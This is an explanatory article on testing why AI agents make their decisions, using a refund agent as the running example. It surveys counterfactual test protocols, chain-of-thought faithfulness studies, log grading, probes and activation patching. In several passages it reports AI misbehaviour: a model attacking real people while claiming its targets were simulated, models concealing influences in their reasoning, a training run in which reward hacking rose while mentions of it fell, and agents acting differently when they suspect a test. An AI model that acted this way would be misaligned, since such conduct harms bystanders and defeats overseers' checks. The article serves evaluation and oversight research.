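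A model can also be wrong to suspect that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

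A test that uses refund tickets is easier to disguise as real work than one that uses a cyberattack. A builder can make small edits to real tickets and mix them into a replay of an ordinary day's work. The agent gets its usual prompt and tools, but the payment system moves no money. If the agent still mentions a test on some tickets, the builder can compare its decisions on those with its decisions on the rest. However, the tickets that made the agent suspicious may differ in other ways that could also affect its decisions.

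### A protocol for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent approves refunds because items are damaged. It could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim and the rivals. Here the rivals are the photo rule, a rule that looks for the word "broken", and a habit of repeating the decision on a similar old ticket.
2. Collect 50 recent tickets about items that arrived damaged, all past the ordinary return window, so that only the damage justifies a refund. Keep them out of the agent's prompt and development cases.
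3. Make four edited versions of each ticket, and write down what each mechanism would do with them before running anything.
4. Have two clerks decide every version without seeing the agent's answers. Replace any ticket on which they disagree or which they find unnatural.
5. Remove anything that gives the answer away, such as a note in the order record that a refund is pending. Such a note would do the work of Hans's keeper.
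6. Run all 250 versions in random order, each in a fresh session, among ordinary tickets. Score the decisions from the payment records. If a person has to judge a reply, hide which version it came from.

The predictions in the third step might look like this.

| Version of the ticket | Damage rule | Photo rule | "Broken" rule | Repeats old decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which says "broken" and has a photo | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
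| Photo removed | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Item intact in text and photo, but the word "broken" remains | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| New names, dates and wording, without the word "broken" | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Uncertain |
| No description of damage and no photo | Ask the customer | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

The damage rule gives the right response in every row. Each rival differs from it in at least two rows, not counting one uncertain prediction. Suppose the agent responds correctly to 48 of the 50 originals, 31 of the tickets without a photo, 45 of those with an intact item, 46 of the reworded ones and 22 of those with no evidence.

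The 45 correct refusals are strong evidence against all three rival rules as the agent's main route, since an agent following any of them would have approved nearly all of those tickets. But the agent also refused 19 damaged items that had no photo, which it should have approved under the damage rule. On some tickets it seems to require both damage and a photo, a rule the shop had not listed. With 50 tickets, the long-run share of damaged items without photos that it gets right could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 74%, so the shop can be confident that there is a problem but can't tell exactly how large it is. In the last version, the agent decided 28 tickets when it should have asked for more information.

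The shop might add to the prompt that a photo is not required and that the agent should ask when a ticket contains no evidence. It would then need 50 new tickets for the next test, because it would have used the first 50 to revise the prompt.

None of these tickets concerns a recall, so the results don't show how the agent would handle the kettle that the manufacturer recalled on day 45. A test for that case would use the same late return with and without a recall notice in a system the agent can read. The shop has to decide what the agent should do before anyone can score the test.

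## Can an agent's explanation or its internal workings settle the matter?

In the shop's test, the refund agent wrongly refused 19 damaged items that had no photo. To find out why, the shop could read the reasoning the agent wrote before each decision, or check the log of what it opened and changed. If the shop runs the model on its own computers, it could also examine the model's internal activity.

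The agent's reasoning is the easiest to read. If it contains "no photo attached, so I can't approve this", the shop will naturally conclude that the agent requires a photo. The shop is then assuming that the reasoning is faithful, meaning the factors given in it are the ones that determined the answer.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a factor whose influence they can measure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

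1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them.

| What the hint said about the wrong option | Cases | Hint acknowledged |
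|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also depends on which classifier is used to measure it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

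Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. A model that is unsure may change its answer whenever the wording changes, and will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. The test then counts its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint did not influence the answer.

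All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, whereas the photo in a refund ticket usually points to the right one. This difference could matter a great deal, because Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles.

An agent's final answer reveals even less than its reasoning. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. The models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. A shop that reads only the agent's message to the customer would miss most of these influences.

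These rates limit what the shop can conclude when the agent's reasoning doesn't mention photos. Suppose the shop initially considers the photo rule and the damage rule equally likely, and an agent that follows the damage rule never mentions photos. If an agent that follows the photo rule mentions photos 70% of the time, then reasoning that discusses only damage lowers the probability of the photo rule from 50% to 23%. If such an agent mentions photos 35.5% of the time, the probability falls only to 39%. Reading more tickets may not help much, because an agent that leaves out the photo once will probably leave it out again.

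### Cutting and changing the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In a truncation test, the researcher keeps only the first part of the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a score:

score = average, over all cut points, of the divergence between p(cut) and p(full).

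Here p(full) is the probability the model gives to an answer after all of its reasoning, and p(cut) is the probability it gives after only part of it. The divergence is zero when the two are equal. If they are 95% and 50%, it is about 0.2 bits, out of a maximum of 1. A score of zero means the answer depends only on the question, but it doesn't show how the model got from one to the other. A refund agent that decides easy tickets without needing to reason would score near zero whether it followed the damage rule or the photo rule.

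Models often settle on an answer before they stop writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point where a model settled on its answer, then corrupted the text before or after it. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when 20% of the earlier text was corrupted, and in 95% when 20% of the later text was. The later text often included passages where the model appeared to recheck its work, but removing them made little difference. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reviews similar findings, including one that cutting the reasoning off early is especially unlikely to change the answers of larger models.

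A reasoning step that has no effect may still describe a real part of the solution. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the last 15% to 30% of the reasoning contributed little or did harm, but noted that the earlier steps may already have been enough. The study covered three models and three tasks, with 100 examples per task.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises another problem. Reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, and a model that rereads its reasoning may copy the answer from there. Corrupting an earlier calculation would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model needed that calculation when it first wrote the reasoning. To avoid this in the refund test, a builder could change "the base is cracked" to "the base is intact" in the agent's reasoning and delete any sentence that states the decision. If the agent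 still approves the refund, it may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have reread the ticket and corrected the mistake.

A paraphrase test rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something in the wording that a human reader would miss. Young cites earlier research showing that models can encode information in ordinary-looking reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the original wording, and it may not have needed the reasoning at all.

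### When training changes the explanation

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

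If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown an improvement even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only two runs. If a grader in the shop marked the agent down for writing that a photo was missing, the agent might likewise stop writing it and still refuse the refund.

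Rewarding a model for passing faithfulness tests can also backfire. *CRoS* (2026) examined models rewarded for changing their answers when their reasoning was cut. These models learned to put less useful information in the reasoning, which made their answers closer to guesses and so more likely to change after any cut. With two rewards of this kind, 27% and 30% of the reasoning explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for the paper's own method. Models rewarded for reacting to inserted errors explored less and corrected themselves less often.

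### Grading the route

A log records what an agent did, regardless of how the agent explains it. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, used logs to grade how coding agents had fixed real bugs from SWE-bench Verified:

1. Label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. Reading a file counts as exploration before the agent edits it and as verification afterwards.
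2. Merge other successful runs on the same bug into a branching map of routes that worked.
3. Score the run from 0 to 100 for how much of the map it covers, how orderly it is, and how closely its stages match those of earlier successes.
4. Call a successful run a "lucky pass" if it scores below 47.

Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky passes. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 77.3% of the bugs it attempted, but 18.7% of its successes were lucky passes.

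| Kind of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| A short run with no verification | 19 |
| A valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

"Lucky" is a misleading label for some of these runs. The 15 valid but unusual runs scored badly partly because they differed from earlier successes. The 41 partial fixes are more serious because the code may still be wrong. Better tests might have revealed this without grading the steps the agent took.

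The method can also miss a bad route that many agents share, because its map comes from runs that passed and so includes common shortcuts. If most successful refund runs check only whether a photo exists, a new run that does the same will get a good score.

A log is more useful for disproving a claim about how an agent makes decisions than for proving one. Suppose the shop believes that its agent inspects each photo for damage. If the log shows that the agent never opened the photo on 30 of 50 tickets, the claim is false for those 30. If the agent opened all 50 photos, the claim could be true, but the log doesn't show whether the contents of the photos affected its decisions.

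### Checking the stated rule

An explanation is more useful if someone can apply it and compare the result with what the model did. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers gave three models the grids as tables of numbers that stood for colours, and asked them to solve each puzzle and state the rule they had found.

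In one puzzle, numbers stand for colours and the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least common numbers, sorted them and picked the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on which number happened to stand for each colour.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
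|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 looks slightly better than people on accuracy alone, but people found the intended rule more often. The comparison is imperfect because people saw pictures instead of numbers, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

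When the models received pictures, their accuracy understated how much they had understood. With tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so a developer who saw only the scores might try to fix the models' reasoning when the problem was partly their vision.

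In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule. The model could still have found the answer another way and then written a rule to fit it. In the puzzle about the middle colour, both rules give the same grid, so the match doesn't show which one the model used. If a tester renumbered the colours so that the middle one had the smallest number, the two rules would give different answers. A stated rule is therefore useful for making predictions that a counterfactual test can check.

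A model's rule may also change from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule was classified the same way all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a single explanation may describe one attempt rather than a stable method.

### Probes and patches

A neural network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a ticket. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from these numbers. If a probe can tell damaged items from undamaged ones on new tickets, the activations contain information about damage.

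The probe itself can learn a shortcut. A probe trained on the shop's original 1,000 tickets might detect photos instead of damage, because the two always went together. Even a probe trained on better tickets can't show that the agent uses the information the probe detects. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* reports that models can encode the structure of a task without using it. The refund agent's activations could likewise contain accurate information about damage while the agent based its decision on the photo.

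Researchers change the activations to test whether the information affects the answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one detail and save the activations from the first. They then run the second input again, but replace its activations at one point with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards the answer to the first input, the information at that point was enough to influence it.

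In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used patching to look for memorisation. They trained two copies of a small, 33-million-parameter model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests and the database used different words, so a user might ask for a "url" when the column was called "website". During training, they gave one copy the schema, which lists the names in the database. The other copy never received it, so it had to memorise which names usually went with which requests.

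| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query right | Names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The memorising model got 93.5% of names right on new requests without seeing the schema, which could easily pass for understanding. Habibi and colleagues then gave both models 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in one name in the schema, and checked three rules:

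- changing the name shifts the model's preference between two answers by more than a set amount;
- patching a single layer of the network restores at least 90% of that shift;
- the layer that works most often across all the pairs also works for this one.

Suppose the preference for the right name is 2.0 with the original schema and 0.5 with the altered one. If patching raises the preference to 1.9, it restores 1.4 of the 1.5 points lost, or 93%, and the pair passes the second rule.

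The model trained with the schema passed all three rules on 76% of pairs, and the memorising model on 59%. These results only partly support Habibi and colleagues' conclusion that the checks reveal a failure that accuracy hides. The memorising model still passed on most pairs, and accuracy on whole queries had already shown a 22-point gap, larger than the 17-point gap in the checks.

Removing the schema separates the two models much more clearly. Accuracy on whole queries fell from 94.0% to zero for the model trained with the schema, while the memorising model got 72.1% right. The memorising model may have passed so many of the checks because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so changing a name in the schema could shift its preference even if it had never learned to look names up.

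Patching can also mislead by putting the network into a state it would never normally reach. The model might then recover the answer through a route it doesn't ordinarily use, so Habibi and colleagues recommend comparing patching with other kinds of intervention.

### When several routes work together

A model may use more than one mechanism for a single task. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total at roughly 92, while another calculated that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together, these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, then carrying the 1.

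The model's explanation describes a valid method, and checking the arithmetic would reveal no errors. The model may have learned to explain sums from text people wrote, but to do them by whatever method helped it predict the answer.

The refund agent could also be combining several kinds of evidence. Suppose it in effect gives each description of damage between 2 and 5 points, depending on how clear it is, adds 2 points for a photo, and approves the refund at 4. It would approve every damaged item with a photo and refuse undamaged items even with one. Without a photo, it would approve only the clearly described cases. That would roughly match the shop's results, where the agent approved 31 of the 50 damaged items without photos. Neither "it goes by damage" nor "it goes by photos" would describe this agent well. To test this explanation, the shop could rewrite the 19 refused tickets with clearer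 descriptions and see whether the agent approves them.

### When the extra evidence is worth having

For some purposes, a correct result is enough. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true no matter how the model found the proof. If a clerk checks every refund before the shop pays it, the shop mainly needs the agent's recommendations to be right. An unfamiliar method can even be an advantage, as in Beger and colleagues' example of searching for new patterns in protein sequences.

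How an agent reaches a result matters more when nobody will check the result, when future cases will differ from the ones the builder tested, or when the attempts themselves can do harm, as repeated refund payments can.

The agent's reasoning is the easiest place to look for ideas about what caused the 19 refusals. Suppose the agent often mentions the customer's previous returns, a factor the shop hadn't considered. The shop can then change the return history on new tickets and see whether the decisions change. This test provides the evidence, but the shop might never have thought to run it without reading the reasoning.

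Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour alone doesn't show which of two explanations is right, as with an agent that follows the damage rule only when it suspects a test. Researchers could look for signs of that suspicion in the activations, then suppress them and see whether the agent's decisions change. A shop that rents a commercial model usually has no access to the activations, so it would have to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator with that access.
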